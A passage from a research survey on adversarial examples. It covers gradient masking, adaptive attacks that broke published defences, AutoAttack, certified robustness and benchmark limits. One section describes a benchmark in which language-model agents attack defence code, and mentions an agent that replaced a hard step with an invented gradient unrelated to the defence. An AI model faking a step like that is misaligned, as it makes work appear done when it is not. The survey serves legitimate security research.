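*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined all nine papers at the ICLR 2018 conference that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, within the threat model each paper had chosen. The other two were PGD training and a variant of it. The defences had claimed to stop an attacker with full knowledge, so the attacks were a fair test of them even if such an attacker is unrealistic, as some critics believe.

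The masking took three forms, and each required a different attack.

**Shattered gradients** occur when one step of the defence has no gradient or a misleading one. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the value to 0.69 leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Raising it past 0.70 flips the seventh digit from 0 to 1.

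Athalye and colleagues attacked such defences with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). A network computes its output in a forward pass and its gradient in a backward pass. BPDA keeps the forward pass unchanged, so the attacker still sees the defence's real output. In the backward pass, it replaces the step that has no useful gradient with a smooth approximation. For thermometer encoding, each digit in the approximation increases gradually once the colour value passes its threshold.

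Many other defences clean up a picture before classifying it, for instance with JPEG compression. If g is the clean-up step and f the classifier, then g(x) is close to x, and the attacker can compute the gradient as if g did nothing:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ the gradient of f at the point g(x)

Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps, but it still gets there.

The thermometer paper reported that its encoding gave 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, or 80% when combined with adversarial training. BPDA reduced these figures to 0% and 30%. Adversarial training alone gives close to 50%, so adding the encoding made the network less robust. The combined network had trained against a weaker attack, so it did not learn to resist BPDA.

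**Stochastic gradients** come from defences that use randomness. One such defence, published at ICLR, resized each picture at random and added a border of random width. The strongest attack tested in the paper used a small fixed set of these changes and reduced accuracy to 32.8%. The paper called an attack on a larger set "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues reduced the defence's accuracy to 0% with expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over fresh random draws at every step. For example, if the true average gradient for one pixel is 1 and the randomness adds noise with a standard deviation of 5, a single draw has the right sign 58% of the time, while the average of 100 draws has it 98% of the time.

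**Vanishing and exploding gradients** come from defences that process a picture in a long loop. The gradient through the loop is a product of many factors, and 100 factors of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003, while 100 factors of 1.1 give nearly 14,000. The attacker can avoid the loop by writing the picture as x = h(z), where h is a smooth function that produces only pictures the loop would leave unchanged, and searching over z.

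Defence-GAN, which uses this kind of loop, replaces each MNIST digit with the closest image that a generative network can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own images, which a perfect version of the defence would have left unchanged. The real version finds the closest image only approximately, and the resulting error was enough to stop these examples from working. BPDA then succeeded on 45% of digits, so the defence was only partially broken.

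### Thirteen more defences in 2020

Later defenders knew about gradient masking, and many argued at length that their defences didn't rely on it. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested thirteen defences from three leading conferences. Mądry was one of the researchers. Most of the thirteen papers had tried an adaptive attack, yet every defence turned out weaker than reported. For six of them, the results on CIFAR-10 were:

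| Defence | Method | Reported accuracy under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | Keeps only the largest outputs of each layer | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | Combines networks that each answer a different yes-or-no question | 57% | Under 5% |
| Ensemble Diversity | Trains several networks to differ in how they rank the wrong classes | 48.4% | 0% |
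| Mixup Inference | Blends each picture with others before classifying it | About 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | Deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture | About 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Uses one adversarially trained detector per class | 55% | 37% |

The budget was about 8 levels, except for Ensemble Diversity, where it was 0.01 (about 2.5 levels). The network used with Mixup Inference scored 42.5% without the defence, so the blending had added almost nothing. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas, so the fact that they broke all thirteen does not give a failure rate for the whole field. The ICLR result is a better guide to that rate because it covered every eligible paper at one conference.

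Often the attacker mainly needed a better loss function. One of the thirteen defences, *The Odds are Odd*, adds random noise to a picture and flags it if the class scores shift in an unusual way. This catches adversarial examples from both PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack. PGD pushes the network to be as confident as possible in a wrong class, so its examples are abnormally confident. Carlini and Wagner's attack stops just past the decision boundary, so a little noise easily changes the label.

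Tramèr and colleagues instead picked an ordinary picture xₜ from another class and minimised the distance between its logits and those of the altered picture x′:

‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖²

The altered picture then looks to the detector much like an ordinary member of the wrong class. The paper had reported detecting 71.4% of attacks. The detector caught 17% of attacks that used the new loss, and none when the attack also averaged over the noise. It now flagged real pictures more often than adversarial ones.

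An attack can also be weak because it optimises the wrong quantity. In one version of asymmetrical adversarial training, a classifier picks a class and the detector for that class must then accept the image. The original attack raised the highest score among all the wrong-class detectors, but that score might not come from the detector for the class the classifier picked. For each wrong class in turn, Tramèr and colleagues first made the classifier choose that class and then raised only its detector's score. This reduced accuracy from 30% to 11%. They had initially expected the defence to hold because its developers seemed to have done everything right.

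### From 48% to 0%

Ensemble Diversity rewards several networks during training for ranking the wrong classes differently, in the hope that a single altered image won't fool them all. Nothing in this design should hide gradients, so Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the original evaluation was flawed. Their attack needed no new loss function.

The paper's own evaluation gave reasons to doubt the defence. At ε = 0.02, the ensemble scored 30.4%, more than the 27.8% of a leading adversarially trained network, but the main text did not comment on this. The ensemble was also tested against a long list of attacks, but three of them were nearly identical.

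Its PGD attack used ten steps, each a tenth of the budget ε, so it could move each colour value by at most ε. PGD starts each value at a random point within ε of the original. The most damaging value can be up to 2ε from that starting point, so many runs probably stopped before reaching it.

Tramèr and colleagues improved the attack one change at a time:

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original PGD, 10 steps | 48% |
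| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per picture | 7% |
| Brendel & Bethge attack on the remaining pictures | 5% |
| Several runs of that attack | 0% |

The Brendel & Bethge attack works in the opposite direction from PGD, starting from a heavily altered picture that the network already gets wrong and moving along the decision boundary towards the original. It wasn't available when the defence's paper came out, but PGD was, and with better settings PGD alone would have reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 7%.

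### Warning signs and guidelines

A developer can catch many of these failures without knowing how to build the winning attack. Athalye and colleagues listed results that should never occur if an attack is working properly:

- A one-step attack beats a multi-step one.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box one. Pictures transferred from another network had reduced thermometer encoding to 67%, while the supposedly stronger direct attack left 80%.
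- Random noise finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
- A larger budget doesn't help, or an attack with no limit still fails on some pictures.

These signs are easy to misread. The error-correcting codes paper reported almost 40% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn any picture flat grey. It presented its curve of accuracy against budget as evidence that the defence did not mask gradients.

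In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues turned such lessons into a long list of checks. One is to double the number of attack steps and see whether accuracy changes, which would have exposed the problem with Ensemble Diversity. Another is to count a picture as a failure if any of the attacks succeeds on it. If one attack succeeds on the first 50 of 100 pictures and a second succeeds on the other 50, each alone leaves 50% accuracy, but an attacker who tries both leaves 0%. The guide's authors also ask developers to release their code and trained models, so that testers don't have to rebuild them. Athalye and colleagues had spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR 2018 defences as testing them.

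Carlini and colleagues warned readers not to follow the list mindlessly. They expected some useless defences to pass every check, and noted that some of the strongest defences, including PGD training, did not pass them all.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow the guidelines could test their defences badly. Their AutoAttack therefore leaves the evaluator no settings to choose. It runs four attacks:

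1. A version of PGD that sets its own step size and uses the cross-entropy loss.
2. The same attack with a different loss, aimed at each of nine wrong classes in turn.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that reaches the decision boundary.
4. Square Attack, which uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

The new PGD explores with large steps first, then refines what it has found with smaller ones. It starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted range. At set checkpoints, if fewer than 75% of recent steps have increased the loss or progress has stalled, it halves the step size and continues from the best point found so far.

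The second attack addresses the rounding error that protects networks with very large logits. For a correctly classified picture, its basic loss is:

−(z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the three highest logits, in descending order. Logits of 5, 2 and 0 give a loss of −3/5, or −0.6. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 leaves the loss at −0.6, so scaling them up can't mask it. The loss rises to zero as z₂ approaches z₁.

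In Croce and Hein's tests on defended networks, changing the loss lowered accuracy more than automating the step size did. With cross-entropy loss, PGD with the automatic step size left an average accuracy of 54.00%, compared with 54.84% for the best ordinary version. Switching to their new loss reduced the average to 48.53%.

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test, and Tramèr and colleagues explained why passing it doesn't prove that a defence is robust. Of the four defences that both teams tested, AutoAttack only partly broke two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely. It also doesn't apply directly to defences that detect and reject inputs. Tramèr and colleagues also argued that for any attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. If a fixed test becomes the standard, developers may design defences to pass it. RobustBench allows for this by listing each model's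 best known accuracy beside its AutoAttack result, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes.

### Defences published after the guidelines

Researchers kept breaking published defences after the guidelines and AutoAttack appeared. In 2022 Croce and others broke nine defences that adapt while classifying an image. In 2023 Carlini broke the AI-Guardian defence with help from a language model. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues counted more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work had shown to be ineffective. Researchers have since broken twelve defences for language models with similar methods.

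The true number of weak defences is probably much higher. Carlini, Rando and colleagues searched ten years of papers and found 1,652 that might concern defences against adversarial examples. They narrowed these to 211 distinct defences with public code, but could get the code from only 46 papers to run. Outdated software and missing instructions caused most of the failures. If nobody else can run a defence, its reported accuracy may never be independently tested.

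*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) says that the cycle of published defences and attacks that break them persists. It still considers adversarial training robust in practice, but says the method scales poorly to large models. According to the paper, no defence yet combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness well enough for deployed systems that handle both text and images.

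### Why the cycle persisted

In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) noted with concern that the thirteen defences had failed in the same ways as earlier ones.

Testing a defence is hard, especially for people trained in machine learning, who aren't used to thinking like attackers. There were also too few qualified reviewers. Each of the three big conferences received between 50 and 100 papers on defences, so some were bound to reach reviewers who couldn't spot a weak test. If each of 75 papers has a 5% chance of reaching such reviewers, there is a 98% chance that at least one will.

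The third reason was that researchers had little incentive to break their own defences. A good attack takes time, and if it succeeds, someone who has spent six months building a defence is left with a negative result, which conferences rarely accept. Carlini didn't accuse anyone of testing badly on purpose.

He also worried about papers that claim too much. He thought reviewers rejected any defence that didn't work under every threat model with very high accuracy, and that nearly every paper that met this standard was wrong. He wanted conferences to accept modest defences with narrow threat models. A weak attack makes a defence look better, so reviewers who favour the highest accuracy will tend to favour the worst tests.

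Researchers have limited reasons to test other people's defences. Carlini, Rando and colleagues note that the field typically doesn't regard breaking a single defence as a contribution, so published attacks tend to break many at once. Such attacks can bring considerable recognition. The paper on the ICLR 2018 defences won a best paper award at ICML, another leading conference, according to a blog review also titled *Obfuscated gradients give a false sense of security* (2018). But a weak defence may go unbroken until someone collects enough similar ones to attack together.

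### Did evaluation improve?

Carlini saw progress too, and the three studies bear him out:

| | 2017 study | 2018 study | 2020 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defences tested | 10 | 9 | 13 |
| Defences whose papers tried adaptive attacks | Almost none | About a third | 10 |
| Defences with code available | 3 | 4 | 13, some on request |
| Defences weaker than reported | 10 | 7 | 13 |

The last row didn't improve, although the middle rows improved a great deal. Developers had learned that they should attack their own defences, but many still did it badly. Some reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

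Breaking defences became easier between 2018, when Athalye and colleagues had to develop new techniques, and 2020, when Tramèr and colleagues needed only known ones. Twelve of the thirteen teams whose defences Tramèr's group attacked replied and confirmed the results. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) credits the stricter standard with greatly reducing the number of weak defences that attract attention.

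In his 2022 talk *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini complained that researchers were still publishing defences that undergraduates could break, whereas cryptographers had needed less than six years to arrive at AES, a cipher he called basically perfect. But he also said that the field had become very good at knowing how to test a defence, for anyone willing to try hard. His assessment seems fair, because better methods helped sceptics expose bad defences but did much less to stop developers from publishing them.

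### AI agents that attack defences

If expert attention is the bottleneck, software that attacks defences by itself could help. AutoAdvExBench tests whether language models can do this. An agent (a language model that can run code and respond to the results) receives a defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 pictures, and must return altered versions of the pictures. The attack succeeds if the defence's accuracy on the altered pictures is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

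The benchmark has 51 real implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. In March 2025, the best agent on the real implementations used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of them (21%), along with 13 of the simplified ones. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the simplified implementations but only six to nine of the real ones, depending on which of the paper's figures is used.

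The agents worked through four stages, and Carlini and colleagues recorded how many real defences Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through each:

| Stage | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on a picture in a usable form | 31 of 51 |
| Make every step differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a one-step FGSM attack | 13 |
| Carry out a multi-step attack | 11 |

Of the 40 failures, 29 came before the agent had a working gradient. Old software was a major obstacle, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. Another was gradient masking, where a gradient exists but doesn't help the attack. The agents never found the right fix for it. In one case, an agent replaced a difficult step with an invented gradient unrelated to the defence.

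These baseline results date from early 2025 and are weak evidence of what agents can do now. Most of the attempts failed because the agents struggled with large, messy codebases. Models have since become much better at working with such code, so current agents would probably break many more of the 51 defences. Models could also have seen published attacks on some of the defences in training, although giving the agents those attack papers directly did not help them much.

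The attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. At that price, a conference could run an agent on every defence submitted to it, and developers would have less reason to skip a serious test. A successful attack is easy to verify, but a failed one is weak evidence of robustness, since the agent may have been unable to install the right version of a library.

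## 2018 to 2026: certified defences and how far benchmark scores have risen

Certified defences can prove that no change to a picture within a set size limit will alter the network's answer, which a failed attack cannot show. A network's certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that it labels correctly and for which it has such a proof. This is a lower bound on robust accuracy, so no later attack within that limit can reduce it.

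### Proofs by bounding each layer

Some methods use a general-purpose solver to determine exactly whether an adversarial example exists, based on the network's arithmetic. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reported that no exact method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations (the outputs of individual units). Larger networks need conservative methods, which either prove a picture safe or give no answer.

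The simplest conservative method is to work out the range of values each unit can take, one layer at a time. Take a made-up picture with two pixels, both at 0.5, and a budget of 0.1, so that each pixel can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. The network has two hidden units, and the correct class leads the only other class by:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

lead = h₁ − 3h₂ − 0.3

On the unaltered picture, the lead is 0.7. Within the budget, h₁ ranges from 0.8 to 1.2 and h₂ from 0 to 0.2, so the lead can't fall below 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.3 = −0.1. This bound is negative, so the method can't certify the picture. At a budget of 0.05, the same calculation gives a lower bound of 0.3, so the method certifies the picture.

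The picture is in fact safe at 0.1 too. The lowest h₁ requires both pixels to be at 0.4, while the highest h₂ requires the first pixel to be at 0.6. No single picture can do both, and the true lowest lead is 0.1. In a deep network, the gap between the bounds and the true values grows from layer to layer until the bounds are useless.

In 2018 Eric Wong and Zico Kolter published a method that keeps track of how the units depend on the pixels. ReLU's bend at zero is what makes the exact problem hard, so they enclosed the bend between straight lines. In the example, x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and over that range h₂ never exceeds 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1. Substituting this line for h₂ gives:

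lead ≥ −0.5x₁ + 2.5x₂ − 0.6

The right-hand side is lowest at x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, where it equals 0.1, so the picture is safe. In a real network, finding this minimum means solving a large linear program. Wong and Kolter used duality, a shortcut from optimisation theory, to get a valid bound without solving the program in full. They also trained networks to improve the bound. Their method follows Mądry's worst-case training, but replaces PGD, which underestimates the worst loss an attacker can cause, with a bound that overestimates it.

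Training a network so that its robustness can be proved greatly reduces its accuracy. RobustBench includes one verifiable CIFAR-10 network, from 2020, with a certified accuracy of 32.24% at 8 levels. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within half a percentage point, as is the case for hardly any other model on the list. But it labels only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly, which is only slightly more than Mądry's network labels correctly under attack.

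### Randomised smoothing

Cohen and colleagues' method avoids the difficult task of analysing a large network. It makes many copies of a picture, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value in each copy, and returns the label that an ordinary classifier gives most often. This procedure is itself a new classifier, called the smoothed classifier, and its robustness follows from these labels alone.

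Suppose the ordinary classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat", and an attacker shifts the picture by δ before the noise is added. The cloud of noisy copies shifts by δ too. The worst case for the defender is that the 10% of copies with other labels all lie on the side the attacker is moving towards, behind a flat boundary at right angles to δ. On a bell curve, the top 10% begins 1.28 standard deviations from the middle, so the boundary is 1.28σ away. Moving the picture towards it reduces the share of "cat" votes to no less than:

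Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

Here p is the original share of votes, Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹ is the reverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. "Cat" keeps its majority as long as this share is above one half, which means as long as the ℓ2 size of the change is below:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the certified radius R is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. A change of size 0.4 could reduce the share of "cat" votes to no lower than 68%. With more than two classes, the radius can be larger if the runner-up has less than 10% of the votes. If "dog" came second with 5%, R would be 0.73.

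Earlier work had used smoothing, including for the first certified ImageNet classifier, but with smaller guaranteed radii. Cohen and colleagues proved that their radius is the largest that can be guaranteed from the votes alone, because for any larger change, some classifier with the same votes would fail. They assumed nothing about the classifier, so their proof applies to a network of any size.

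The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. On a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, noise with σ = 0.5 typically has an ℓ2 size of about 194, some 300 times the radius of 0.64. The classifier has to recognise pictures through this noise, which reduces its accuracy. Cohen and colleagues reported these results on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes:

| Certified ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Noise level σ |
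|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 1.00 |

In 2022 Carlini, Tramèr, Kolter and others raised the figure at radius 0.5 to 71% without training a new network. They used an existing diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, to clean each noisy copy. An existing classifier then labelled the cleaned copies. The proof still holds because the two models together count as one classifier.

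The votes come from a sample, so the guarantee is statistical, and a large radius requires many votes. Suppose every noisy copy gets the same label, σ is 0.5, and the defender accepts a 0.1% chance that the certificate is wrong:

| Noisy copies | Share of votes this establishes | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | At least 93.3% | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | At least 99.3% | 1.23 |
| 100,000 | At least 99.993% | 1.91 |

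Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies of each picture to compute their certificates. A product that only needed the label could use fewer, but would still run its network many times for every input.

The certificate covers only very small changes. Spread evenly over a 224-by-224 picture, an ℓ2 change of 0.5 moves each colour value by a third of a level. The usual ℓ∞ budget on ImageNet is 4 levels, and a change that uses all of it has an ℓ2 size of about 6.1, twelve times the certified radius. The proof doesn't apply to rotating the picture or blocking part of it. It guarantees only that the label stays the same, even if that label was wrong to begin with. Smoothing addresses the complaint that defences keep getting broken, but only for a narrower threat model than the one unproven defences target.

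### From 44% to 74% on CIFAR-10

Most of the effort since 2018 has gone into adversarial training without proofs, and RobustBench, which ranks models by their best known robust accuracy, keeps the record. These models set the successive records on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8 levels, with Mądry's network as the starting point:

| Year | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | What the model added |
|---|---|---|---|
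| 2018 | 44.04% | 87.14% | PGD training |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% | Extra unlabelled photographs |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% | Extra photographs and a much larger network |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% | Better ways to vary the training pictures |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% | 50 million synthetic pictures and a modified network |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 300 million synthetic pictures, a larger network and more computation |

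Several of these changes were made at the same time, but other leaderboard entries help to separate their effects. Better training methods raised scores substantially by themselves. By 2022, the network design that Mądry's group had used reached 58.04% with no extra or synthetic pictures, though its clean accuracy was slightly lower than in 2018. In a 2020 paper, extra photographs raised the same large network's score by almost nine points, from 57.14% to 65.87%. A smaller network trained with the extra photographs scored 62.76%, so size added about three points.

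Synthetic pictures then replaced the extra photographs. The image generators were trained on CIFAR-10's training set, so RobustBench lists the resulting classifiers as using no extra data. The quality of the synthetic pictures mattered more than their number. One network design reached 63.38% robust accuracy with 100 million pictures from an older generator and 67.31% with 20 million from a better one. These results fit Schmidt and colleagues' argument that robust training needs more data than ordinary training.

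Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) make an even clearer comparison in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, because they varied only the mix of training pictures. They used a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Its accuracy under PGD rose from 56.85% when trained only on CIFAR-10's own pictures to 73.77% when 90% of the pictures were synthetic. A larger version, trained for five times as long as usual, reached 74.97% under AutoAttack, with 95.76% clean accuracy. That beats the top leaderboard entry, but the model isn't listed there.

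The top score on the RobustBench leaderboard has not changed since 2024. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, notes that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from that year, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks the network with that score first. The leaderboard therefore understates the best published result, but only by about a point.

Further testing overturned some apparent records. A method called MeanSparse takes a trained network and removes small variations in its units' outputs around their average. It raised the leading network's AutoAttack score to 75.28%, but an attack using BPDA, which works around missing gradients, lowered this to 73.10%, below the network's score without MeanSparse. A 2021 defence fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers transferred attacks from the network it was built on. Without this correction, the higher score would appear in the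 table above as a record for 2021.

Robust models' clean accuracy (their accuracy on unaltered images) has improved along with their robustness, but it still trails that of the best ordinary models. Bunzel compared all 186 robust models on four RobustBench leaderboards with ordinary ones and found that none matched the best ordinary model. On CIFAR-10, the best ordinary classifier scores 99.50% and the leading robust one scores 93.68%, so the robust one makes about thirteen times as many errors.

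### ImageNet

ImageNet photographs are closer than CIFAR-10 images to what a product would handle. Robust accuracy has risen on ImageNet too, though with half the perturbation budget (4 levels). Bunzel gives 62.12%, from a MeanSparse model, as the highest AutoAttack score on RobustBench's ImageNet list. That figure may well be too high, given what happened on CIFAR-10.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) report the best published result in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. They trained a network with a billion parameters on more than a billion captioned pictures from the web. Its accuracy was 71.0% under AutoAttack, compared with 59.6% for the previous best, and 83.9% on unaltered pictures, up from 78.9%. Both figures rose, which suggests that part of the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy comes from too little data.

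Training took about twelve times as much computation as the previous best, and would have taken some 250 times as much with full-size images and strong attacks throughout. To reduce the computation, the researchers spent most of the training on shrunken images with attacks of one or two steps, then finished with a short period of full-size images and three-step attacks.

Larger networks needed more varied data to be worth the extra computation. Wang and colleagues' "huge" network was only 0.2 points more robust than their "large" one when trained on the standard ImageNet collection of 1.28 million pictures, but 2.2 points more robust when trained on a collection ten times the size. They saw no sign of robustness levelling off at the largest scale they tried.

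### Scaling laws and the price of further gains

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues tried to predict how far scaling could raise scores on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). They used a scaling law, a formula that predicts a network's loss from its size and training data, to reach the current record of 73.71%.

They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures. Seven settings of their picture generators gave data of different quality, from poor to almost indistinguishable from CIFAR-10 by a standard measure. They then fitted this formula to the loss on attacked test pictures:

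loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Higher-quality images lower both B and E.

The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and number of pictures. With good synthetic pictures, 100 times the computation is best used on a network about 9 times as large and about 11 times as many pictures. With the worst pictures, a simpler version of the analysis favours a network about 29 times as large and only 3.5 times as many pictures, because more bad data doesn't help much.

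By this standard, the previous leaders had used networks that were too large and trained them on too few pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues tested the prediction by training a network of 79 million parameters with the same amount of computation as an earlier leader with 267 million. The smaller network scored 71.59% and the larger one 70.69%. This is good evidence for the formula within the range they explored, and the smaller network also takes less computation to run.

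The record came from a larger network trained on 500 million samples, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Matching human performance would take an estimated 10³⁰ operations, hundreds of millions of times as many, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of 2024. Under the formula, accuracy would level off at around 90% even with perfect synthetic images and unlimited computation.

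These are long extrapolations from one family of convolutional networks and one training method. Wu and colleagues' transformer slightly beat the record soon afterwards, and a better method could change the curve altogether, as better training images did in 2023. The estimate applies to scaling up the 2024 method, which would probably take more computing than anyone will use.

### When the attack changes what the picture shows

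To investigate why the limit is 90% rather than 100%, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test pictures that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the altered versions and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then did the same for the originals.

On average, the people correctly labelled about 64% of the altered pictures that had fooled the network, a quarter fewer than they did of the originals. GPT-4's accuracy was 44%. If people also correctly labelled every picture that the network did, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the limit in the scaling law.

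The researchers counted an altered picture as valid if at least two of the four raters gave it the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. Of the 2,629 altered pictures, 727 were invalid. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most raters made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had produced a recognisable object of another class. The rest showed no clear object.

The assumption that changes within the budget leave a picture's content intact failed for about 7% of the test set, with a budget of 8 levels and pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. It probably fails less often for a weak network, which an attacker can fool with changes that look like noise. Fooling a robust network requires changing features that people also use, so the benchmark becomes less fair as networks improve.

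Without the invalid pictures, the network's score rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimated human score rises to 96.46%. So the highest achievable score on the full benchmark is nearer 90% than 100%, and the best networks are closer to it than they appear. But people could still read the pictures in 1,902 of the network's 2,629 failures (72%), so most of the remaining gap is a real weakness.

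The exact ceiling is uncertain. Three raters from the research team are a small and unusual sample, and GPT-4's votes helped decide which pictures were valid. The attack was also designed to fool the network. One designed to fool people would presumably lower their score, so 90.46% isn't a measure of human robustness. The close match with the scaling law may be partly luck.

Adversarial robustness also does not guarantee that a network classifies images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet networks confidently disagreed. For example, one network might label a picture a lion and the other a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each of the four networks matched their choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while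 the majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

The test's design helps explain the figures near 50%. Whenever two networks choose opposite labels and a person has to pick one, exactly one network agrees with the person, so the average over all the networks has to be 50%. A fairer test used 17 other robust networks that had played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. These pictures weren't small alterations of photographs, so the result doesn't contradict the networks' robust accuracy, but it shows that robust accuracy guarantees little about other inputs.

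### Is it the right benchmark?

Peter Lorenz and colleagues had also objected to the budget, arguing in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) that changes of 8 levels are unrealistically strong. Simple detectors and human observers could spot nearly all of the pictures AutoAttack altered, so a real system might not need a robust classifier to stop them. They also found that attacks became easier to detect at higher resolutions, and concluded that little about practical applications can be inferred from results on CIFAR-10.

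The argument about detectors is weak because AutoAttack is not designed to evade them. Carlini and Wagner had already broken ten detectors in 2017 with attacks designed to do so. The objection to CIFAR-10 is stronger, although the leaderboard's main finding, that adversarial training works better with more data and larger networks, also held on ImageNet. The criticism and the invalid images that Bartoldson and colleagues found together make a good case that 8 levels is too large a budget for such small images.

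Attackers also don't have to respect the budget, which is a more serious problem. The MNIST network that Mądry's group trained against ℓ∞ changes was much less robust to ℓ2 changes. In 2023 Sihui Dai and colleagues introduced MultiRobustBench, a benchmark described in *Auto-ART* (2026), and tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack, including spatial distortions and changes of colour, at 20 strengths each. Defences had improved on average, but against the worst attack for each model, all 16 did worse than random guessing.

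That test is severe because a model's worst-case score depends on its weakest point among 180 combinations, and on how strong the designers made the strongest settings. A model with a low score may still withstand most attacks, but an attacker needs only one that works, so the average is the wrong measure of security.

Training against one kind of change does give some protection against others, and scale increases it. Wang and colleagues trained their ImageNet network only against ℓ∞ changes, then tested it with two other norms:

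| Type of attack | Budget | Previous best | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ (used in training) | 4/255 | 59.6% | 71.0% |
| ℓ2 (not used in training) | 2 | 56.2% | 70.4% |
| ℓ1 (not used in training) | 75 | 33.8% | 46.7% |

The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, so a limit on it still allows large changes to a few pixels. Network design can also improve robustness. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) changed how their networks first process the pixels, and robustness to ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks rose by more than robustness to the ℓ∞ attacks used in training.

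These substantial gains suggest that adversarial training does more than teach a network to resist one test. But the attacks in both studies make only limited changes to pixel values, and don't include the rotations, patches and recolouring that anyone with an image editor can try. Under the ℓ1 attacks, even the most robust ImageNet network misclassifies more than half of the pictures.

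## 2018 to 2024: the dispute over whether research studied the right attacker

Robust accuracy measures how well a model withstands an attacker who stays within a perturbation budget. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, doubted that such attackers exist. They found that well over fifty recent papers on defences used nearly the same rules, in which the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and can change it by at most ε. They then searched for a real product whose attackers face that restriction, and sorted attackers by how much freedom they have:

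| What the attacker has to achieve | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody can tell the altered input from a given original | None found |
| The original content survives | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| The input seems ordinary to people nearby | Getting a banned person past face recognition cameras and guards |
| The input delivers a message or a working program | Spam and malware |
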